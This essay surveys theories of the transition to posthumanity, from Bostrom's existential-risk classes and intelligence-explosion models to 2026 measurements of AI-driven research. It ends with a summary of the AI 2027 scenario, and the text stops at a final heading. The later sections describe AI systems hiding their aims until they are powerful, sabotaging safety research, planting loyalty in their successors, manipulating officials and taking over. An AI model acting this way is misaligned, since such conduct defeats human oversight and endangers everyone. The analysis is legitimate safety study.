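# The transition from a human to a posthuman society and the ways it could fail for good

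## The question Bostrom posed in 2002, and the terms needed to answer it

A posthuman society is a civilisation whose leading members far exceed present human capacities, whether they are enhanced humans, emulated brains or artificial minds. No such society exists, but philosophers, economists and AI researchers have tried to work out how one might come about and which mistakes along the way would be irreversible. They disagree about how fast the change would happen, who or what would steer it, and whether the worst outcomes would come from a sudden disaster or gradual change.

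The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its usual form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that accelerating technology might soon bring humankind to a critical phase, so people needed to understand the "transition dynamics" from a human to a posthuman society, and above all "the ways in which things could go terminally wrong". Most of the paper catalogues these ways, from nuclear war to particle accelerator accidents. The catalogue matters less now than the paper's vocabulary, which later writers still use, sometimes to dispute it.

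### What counts as posthuman

In 2002 Bostrom dealt with the word in a footnote: a society of technologically enhanced beings, much cleverer and longer-lived than people are now, which we might one day become. He gave thresholds later. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009) he called a condition posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

- a population of more than one trillion persons
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
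- a large share of people whose cognitive capacities lie more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum
- near-complete control over what the senses take in, for most people and most of the time
- psychological suffering as a rare event
- any other change of comparable size or depth

A society needs only one of the listed features to count as posthuman. If medicine could hold everyone's mortality rate at that of a twenty-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years, and a society of otherwise ordinary people would qualify. Bostrom conceded that the list was vague and arbitrary. He deliberately did not require changes to human nature, because he wanted the term to mark a level of technological or economic development, however people reach it. The term does not imply approval, since two of his four classes of failure are posthuman worlds. For the transition,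 the condition on cognitive capacity probably matters most, because minds far abler than ours could bring about many of the other changes.

There are three main routes. People could alter their own biology, with treatments against ageing and with drugs or other techniques that sharpen thought.

They could also copy brains into computers. An emulation (Bostrom's word is "upload") is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, engineers would slice preserved brain tissue and scan it under arrays of microscopes. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would run the result. With better scanners and more computing power, engineers would need to understand less neuroscience first. Bostrom thought emulation would almost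 certainly produce a posthuman condition, because of its effects on population, lifespan and control of the senses.

The remaining route is to build minds that are not copied from a human. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as people. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow quickly once machines matched people in general reasoning. The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965, writing that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

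None of this determines how fast the transition would happen. Bostrom described both a gradual climb into the posthuman range and an abrupt leap. He noted that people who expect a leap usually also expect it within a few decades, although neither belief implies the other.

### Terminal and endurable harm

To define "terminally wrong," Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people are at risk) and intensity (how badly each would suffer), with probability as a further dimension. He gave an example for every cell of the grid except the last, which covers the risks his paper is about.

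| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Even an enormous harm is endurable if the affected population can recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their potential to live the life they aspire to; permanent enslavement is one of Bostrom's examples. He classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as an endurable harm for humankind, which could eventually recover, though it could be terminal for the peoples it persecuted. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

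Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them repeatedly, but trial and error cannot work for a disaster that permanently ends humanity's prospects. Bostrom concluded that people would have to foresee such disasters and pay for precautions before one had ever happened.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to Bostrom's grid classing genocide as a local terminal harm. It argues that those who commit genocide want to permanently replace some ways of being human with another. They therefore already curtail humanity's potential permanently, which makes genocide more than a local harm. The grid does account for the fact that a destroyed people never recovers, since that is what "terminal" means at the local level. But it doesn't settle whether that loss is also a drastic loss to humankind, because the answer depends on what one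 thinks humanity's potential contains. This difficulty is greater when the outcome is a posthuman world.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, and borrowed part of the naming from T. S. Eliot's lines about the way the world ends.

A **bang** is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

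In a **crunch**, human life goes on but humanity never becomes posthuman. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to rule the world, use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and stop technological progress for good.

A **shriek** is a posthuman world that achieves only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. For example, one emulated person could enhance itself far beyond everyone else and remake the world to suit its own preferences.

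In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually but irrevocably loses all or almost all of what people value. In Bostrom's main case, evolution favours types of posthumans that we would not value.

The classes sort outcomes, so one cause can lead to more than one class. Bostrom lists a faulty superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. A repressive world government produces a crunch if it prevents posthumanity, and a shriek if it rules a posthuman world and wastes its potential. The boundaries between classes are also somewhat imprecise. In the example of the calculating device, an intelligence that originated on Earth survives, which does not quite fit the definition of a bang.

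Because Bostrom counts crunches as existential disasters, a world that stayed human forever, however comfortably, would have suffered one. He accepted this, writing that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be nil, since the failure to develop it would itself be such a disaster.

### How likely he thought them

Bostrom ranked the bangs in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, though he would have reconsidered them if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He gave shrieks "substantial probability". He called the evolutionary whimper a serious concern for long-term strategy. It might take a very long time to play out, but near-term choices could start a process that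 nobody could stop.

For all existential disasters together he thought it misguided to set the probability below 25%, and he added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his "subjective opinion", and it was one. The paper does describe a direct method of calculation. Give each way of failing a probability *p*, and the chance of success is

1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ),

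which is exact only if no two of the disasters can both happen. But Bostrom put no numbers on the separate disasters, so the 25% did not come out of that sum. He also weighed indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that most civilisations destroy themselves once they reach a certain level of technology. By his own account that argument gives only subtle hints about our chances.

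The period is also unclear. Bostrom's 2002 sentence sets no date, and the discussion around it covers "a couple of centuries or less". When he restated the figure in 2009, he applied it to the present century, which is a stronger claim. He cited it alongside the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance that humanity would fail to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that our odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even. Bostrom suspected a publication bias, since people who find the threats severe are more likely to write books about them. By 2013 he was reporting 10–20% for the century as fairly typical among those who had studied the matter, which was lower than the minimum he had given earlier. These numbers are the beliefs of a small, self-selected group and a poor basis for comparing scenarios. Bostrom's case did not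 need them to be precise, because he held that a risk of about 1% would still deserve very serious attention.

### The revision of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom dropped the colourful names and replaced posthumanity with technological maturity as the scheme's central concept. Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. "Humanity" in this version means Earth-originating intelligent life, so a future in which our species changes into something else, or is replaced by successors, need not be a catastrophe.

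| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity ends before it reaches technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Shriek, and part of whimper |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | The rest of whimper |

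"Dismally" means that the civilisation can realise only a small part of the value otherwise within reach, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this later. Permanent stagnation includes a collapse without recovery, a plateau, and an endless cycle of collapse and regrowth. Any plan to delay the transition also risks permanent stagnation.

Flawed realisation comes in two forms. In an unconsummated realisation, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. For example, machines might replace biological minds and turn out to have no conscious experience, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with arguably nobody to enjoy it. In an ephemeral realisation, things start well but then degenerate because the initial arrangement could not last. Bostrom's examples include splintering into rival factions and harmful competition among machine intelligences. Both of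 these dangers threaten a civilisation that has failed to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

In 2002 Bostrom treated the evolutionary danger as the leading whimper, a decline that sets in after posthumanity arrives. By 2013 he had moved it to flawed realisation, as a defect already present in the starting arrangement. Subsequent ruination then mainly covers outside threats, such as hostile aliens. Bostrom thought people today could do little about those except reach maturity in good order. He also thought ruination improbable after a sound start, because a civilisation spread over many space colonies is hard to destroy and would have few dangerous inventions left to stumble on. If he is right, humanity's long-term future depends almost entirely on the transition.

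Bostrom also revised the grid, replacing "terminal" with "crushing" and extending scope across generations. A harm now counts as existential only if it affects all or almost all future generations, which excludes a short-lived global tyranny.

### Who says what is desirable

Bostrom defined a shriek using the word "desirable", and he acknowledged that "unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks." He thought some scenarios would count as shrieks on almost any reasonable view. Whether others count depends entirely on the standard of desirability. For example, if a good posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people now alive, a smooth and peaceful transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died first. Bostrom left open whether this standard is correct. Whimpers raise the same problem, since their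 definition refers to "the things we value".

In 2013 Bostrom conceded that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. He wrote that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive definitions, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination do not. Stagnation can be recognised without a value judgement, but treating it as a calamity still requires the judgement that humanity ought to go further. Bostrom argued that if we do not yet know which outcomes are best, we should preserve our options by aiming for a future in which wiser successors have both the power and the inclination to find out.

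Critics find the values more contentious than this suggests. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, objects that the field defines existential risk by lost value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists, as Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* describes them, hope that science will let people become posthuman; longtermists give great weight to the far future.) The objection is weakest for sudden extinction, which people of almost every outlook condemn. It is stronger for crunches and shrieks, where people may survive in large numbers and disagree about whether anything went wrong.

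Another objection is that the scheme is all-or-nothing. Bostrom recommended a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. MacAskill and Assadi reply in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that this exclusive focus makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. If many futures lie in between, early events can make the long run much better or worse without any existential disaster. Describing such events requires two more terms.

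Path-dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls it persistent if the effects are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Forethought points out that it differs from strong path-dependence only in degree. Society can still change after lock-in. For example, if one country came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might change many times while the range of likely futures stayed narrower than before.

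## One project or machine pulls far ahead of the rest

In the oldest detailed scenario, one AI system, or the project that runs it, improves so fast that nobody else can catch up, and its goals then determine everyone's future. For this to happen, AI has to speed up its own improvement, most of the gain has to stay with one actor, and that actor has to be able to turn ability into power. Critics often accept some of these claims but reject at least one.

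In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

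In one of the shrieks Bostrom described in 2002, such an explosion produces a single winner, an emulated person who outgrows everyone else. He supposed that brain emulation arrives before human-level AI. An uploaded mind is easier to improve than a biological one, because engineers can run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its architecture. Past some point the upload could work out its own improvements, and each smarter version would be better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload would become superhuman while everybody else stayed near human level. It could then invent new technologies quickly and, if it wished, stop anyone else from uploading.

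### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom turned this sketch into a general account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its central relation is

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when even a lot of good work yields little. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the optimisation power. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point where the system itself starts to supply most of it. After that, making the system more able also increases optimisation power.

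Let *I* stand for the system's ability, and suppose that after the crossover optimisation power is proportional to it, say *cI*. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*k*, which gives *I* = *I*₀e^(*ct*/*k*).

This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls as ability rises, for example as *k*/*I*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*²/*k*. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and in the equation ability becomes infinite at time *k*/(*cI*₀). Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but a system that followed it for a while would reach its limits very quickly. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, growth is linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

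Self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because a machine can keep designing better machines while progress slows down. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting minutes, hours or days. A fast takeoff would probably leave one project alone in front, while a slow one would give several projects time to develop side by side.

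### The same idea with numbers in it

Recalcitrance has no obvious unit, which makes the equation hard to test. Later researchers have restated it in quantities they can at least try to estimate. Researchers at Forethought use a version that covers only software. It holds the stock of chips fixed and assumes that AI does all the research, so progress comes only from better algorithms and data. The key number, *r*, is how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work.

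To double software efficiency, researchers have to multiply their cumulative input by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much AI research per month. With 2^(1/*r*) times the work and twice the labour, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the eleventh doubling, relative to the first |
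|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 19.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 |

Recalcitrance, in Bostrom's terms, is proportional to ability raised to the power 1/*r* − 1, so as ability grows it falls if *r* is above 1 and rises if *r* is below 1. At *r* = 1.2, an endless series of doublings in ability would take about nine times as long as the first doubling. At *r* = 0.7, progress continues but soon becomes slow. The difference between these two values is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of *r*.

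Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined *r* with three other quantities:

- the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research
- the distance between present software and the effective limits to how good it can get
- the diminishing returns to parallel labour, since doubling the number of researchers at work less than doubles the pace

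Forethought's summary of the results gives about a 60% chance that software improvements will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten. Progress is measured in years at the recent rate, which reflects improvements in both chips and software.

Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold software gain could mean. A company might begin with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. It could end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human and surpassing the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers, so the 60% and 20% are best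 read as their considered judgement.

The assumption that AI does all the research on fixed chips may hide serious bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow from Good's premise if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback loop runs short of some input. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI workers, and smarter workers may not make up for a shortage of experiments.

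AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing needed for that stage, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls at the stage AI can't improve.

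Some algorithms may also help only at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. If *T* is fixed, capability can never exceed *T*², however good the algorithms become. Work by the computer scientist Hans Gundlach and others suggests that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs. But that may be because developers looked for methods that suited the growing supply of chips, and a fixed supply would give them a reason to look for others.

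### From a lead to a decisive advantage

The faster ability grows, the larger the gap in ability that a given lead in time produces. Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. If ability doubles every year, the leader's ability is 2^0.5 times the follower's, or about 1.4 times. If ability doubles every month, the ratio is 2^6, or 64.

The rest of the world also has chips, so the leader needs more than a better model. A leader with a fifth of the world's AI chips and a six-month lead in software would have about a third as much AI labour as everyone else combined if software efficiency doubled every year, and about sixteen times as much if it doubled every month. This counts AI labour simply as software efficiency times chips. But the gap lasts only as long as the rapid growth does. If software reaches a ceiling, the others get there six months later, or sooner if they steal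 the leader's model, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to let one actor dominate the world completely. An actor that used it to take control would form a singleton, the single highest-level decision-maker described earlier. *Superintelligence* lists the skills an intelligent system could use to gain control: improving itself, planning strategically, persuading and manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, and earning money. In the book's takeover scenario, the system hides its aims while it gathers resources, and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it.

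Several of these steps happen outside a computer. New weapons need factories and experiments, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time however clever the experimenter is. A system that relies on people to run power stations and make chips also has a reason not to fight them yet, and a government that notices the danger in time can cut the power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, because a computer can check the results of optimisation tasks quickly and with few resources. A project might then train AI 64 times as efficiently as its rivals but have no such lead in diplomacy or manufacturing.

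The type of growth also affects who gains from it. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: one in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that includes chip production as well. The paper expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because it needs only the chips that company already has. It expects a full-stack explosion to involve many countries and industries, which would spread power more widely.

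A leader will dominate the rest only if it also wants to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom discussed this case and thought human organisations have reasons for restraint that a machine might lack. People disagree and doubt their own plans, and most care little about having a thousand times more once they have plenty. A machine that wanted as much as possible of something, and had no colleagues to persuade, might have no reason to hold back.

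### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether the gain stays in one place

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this scenario in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both thought machine intelligence could transform the world quickly, but Hanson, who forecast an economy of emulated brains, denied that one project would outgrow everyone else.

Hanson's main argument came from the history of innovation. Most progress consists of many small improvements, which people in different places make and then sell, copy or leak. A firm with slightly better tools gains an edge, but it still buys most of what it uses from others, and others soon learn from it. Farming and industry each sped up growth enormously without letting the first farm or factory take over the world. He thought an AI would likewise need a vast store of knowledge and particular skills, which no small team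 could build alone. To win outright, a project would have to find a few insights worth more than everything the rest of the world knew, and keep them secret.

Yudkowsky answered by pointing to the evolution of the human brain. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same overall design, yet the differences gave people power over every other species. Chimpanzees could not keep up by trading innovations with humans. He also argued that past rates of economic growth would be a poor guide to a world with an AI that could redesign itself, because researchers' brains had stayed the same throughout the economic record. He compared this change to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, whose behaviour changed once each neutron produced, on average, slightly more than one further neutron.

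Yudkowsky and Hanson came back to the question in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any earlier program without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple architecture could replace a huge store of human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is a single game with fixed rules, and that general ability might still depend on many separate skills. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason for doubt in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, many people will have built slightly worse ones, which will already be changing the economy. He therefore expected a fast transition that begins in a world that already has powerful AI.

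I think both sides' arguments hold up, but they apply to different questions. Yudkowsky's analogy supports the possibility of a threshold beyond which growth becomes self-sustaining. It doesn't show that only one project will cross it. If several cross within weeks of each other, the competition Hanson describes may continue, but much faster. The history Hanson cites is weaker evidence about a leader that keeps its research secret and uses its own AI in place of suppliers and outside experts.

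### The evidence from 2026

Until recently nobody could test any of this, because AI did little AI research. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, now publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the scale runs from no AI involvement to work with no human in the loop. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt under human supervision. By that standard it led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the work Anthropic measured.

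The index measures who does the work, not how fast it advances. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined the speed more directly. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind the report, and said the overall argument did not consider that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

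METR then spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

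This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has a substantial effect, but it has large gaps. The measure may exaggerate the overall gain because it covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

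The pace of AI progress can double because of a one-off boost or because improvements feed further improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. An acceleration alone therefore doesn't show that progress is feeding itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics, but traced it to reasoning models.

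Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop had passed its threshold. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress.

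Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They put the last quantity at 6.5, so each extra index point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues considered very likely an overestimate. Even at face value, a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to only about 9% per point.

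The gap between 9% and 15% depends on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work rose a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the recent figure would already be about 15%. The result therefore supports "probably not yet" better than it supports any estimate of how far away the threshold is.

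The known bottlenecks also might not stop one project from pulling far ahead. METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a research note by two of the paper's coauthors on an earlier version of it, could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. METR's November assessment found no convincing evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic within the next twelve months, although METR's view had changed during the work and it might have missed some.

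All of this evidence concerns acceleration. The scenario also needs one project to break away, and the evidence for that is weaker. OpenAI's figure suggests that at least two rivals are running the same loop at the same time, as Hanson would expect. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, the methods are valuable and rivals could copy them, so how far the gains spread depends partly on how well companies keep secrets.

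### How a runaway lead would become a terminal failure

Dominance by one actor is a terminal failure only if that actor has bad goals and nobody can change them afterwards. A singleton with good aims might prevent wars and the harmful competition that Bostrom feared among posthumans.

*Superintelligence* gives two reasons to expect trouble from a machine's goals. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not care about people. He also argues that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better if they stayed switched on, kept their goals and acquired more resources. Such a system could drive humans extinct without hating them, because people might try to stop it and they use land and energy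 that it could use for its own goals. Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks would put this extinction under "bangs".

Testing might not reveal the problem beforehand. While a system is weak, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, because good behaviour gets it released and trusted. Bostrom called the change in its behaviour once it is powerful a treacherous turn. The argument assumes that the system understands its situation and plans well ahead. In a slow takeoff, less capable systems would probably try to deceive developers clumsily and fail, and developers could learn from the failures. A fast takeoff would leave little time to learn, which is why Cunningham and colleagues list a greater risk from misaligned AI among the likely effects of a sudden acceleration.

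People might also survive in a world built around one agent's mistaken or selfish goals, which would be a shriek. The agent could be a superintelligence with badly written instructions, an upload, or a small group that controlled the first superintelligence. Rivals, successors or neighbouring states can correct an ordinary government's mistakes, but this agent would be far more capable than anyone who objected and would have strong reasons to protect its goals from change. Bostrom thought that a world shaped by one selfish upload's preferences could be worse than worthless.

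## AI 2027, a scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a runaway lead month by month, with dates and numbers that readers could check later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Their research group, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, and scrapped many drafts along the way. The first finished version ended in human extinction. They then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

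### From coding assistant to Agent-4

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 it focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and it then uses each model to help build the next.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of algorithmic research, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 times |
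| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 times |

A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues take to be about half of AI progress, so they equate a fourfold gain in algorithms with roughly a doubling of overall progress. A shortage of chips for experiments limits the multiplier. By September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but algorithmic research is only 50 times faster.

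In mid-2026, China starts merging its AI research around the company DeepCent. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so it relies partly on espionage, and it steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By September DeepCent is two months behind, so the people who would have to order an American pause see any pause as dangerous.

Agent-4 has the wrong goals because of how OpenBrain trained it. Training rewarded success at hard tasks, and the trainers could tell honest answers from honest-looking ones only on a narrow range of checkable questions. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the company's written rules as a nuisance. OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor, Agent-5, so rather than try to escape, it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

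OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence of this. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

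### The race ending

In the original version, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is superb at office politics and soon advises senior officials. It could probably attempt a coup at this stage, but people could still switch it off, so it prefers to let them hand over power voluntarily. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

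During 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI tells Chinese leaders the same about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both peoples but is a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. By 2030 Consensus-1 needs the land where people live for its factories, and it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

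This is a bang in Bostrom's terms, although Consensus-1 survives, spreads into space and keeps scans of human brains for study or possible revival.

### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that let copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated older copies about their past research, and the copies contradict one another, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

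Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and it still has bad goals, but it can't plot without someone noticing. By watching how its reasoning responds to different kinds of training, the researchers learn to build Safer-2, which has the intended goals. Meanwhile the President shuts down the rival American projects and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. This makes up for the time lost to the slowdown. A superintelligence, Safer-4, arrives in April 2028. Diseases and poverty recede, and people begin to settle the solar system.

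Humanity survives, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect most people in this world to fare very well by the standards of 2025, but that does not by itself make the ending a success. The Oversight Committee, by now five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials including the President, decides what the superintelligence may do. Its members can read each other's conversations with the AI, so none of them can secretly use it to plot against the others, but this does not protect anyone outside the committee. The public version of Safer-4 has secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. In 2030 the AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government, and a world government follows, with United Nations branding but obvious American control.

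Part of the arrangement is also permanent by design. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, never had the right goals, and it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in return for a share of the resources in space. The White House knows about the deal, but Beijing doesn't. A jointly designed AI then enforces it, and that duty overrides any later order or attempt at retraining. This is lock-in in the strict sense, but whether it is also a shriek depends on what the committee and its successors want, and hardly anyone outside could correct them. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the committee to C. S. Lewis's "conditioners", a generation able to shape all later ones as it pleases, and say they don't recommend this path. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a later proposal for a verified slowdown agreed between the major powers, with Larsen as its spokesman.

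### How much depends on the vote

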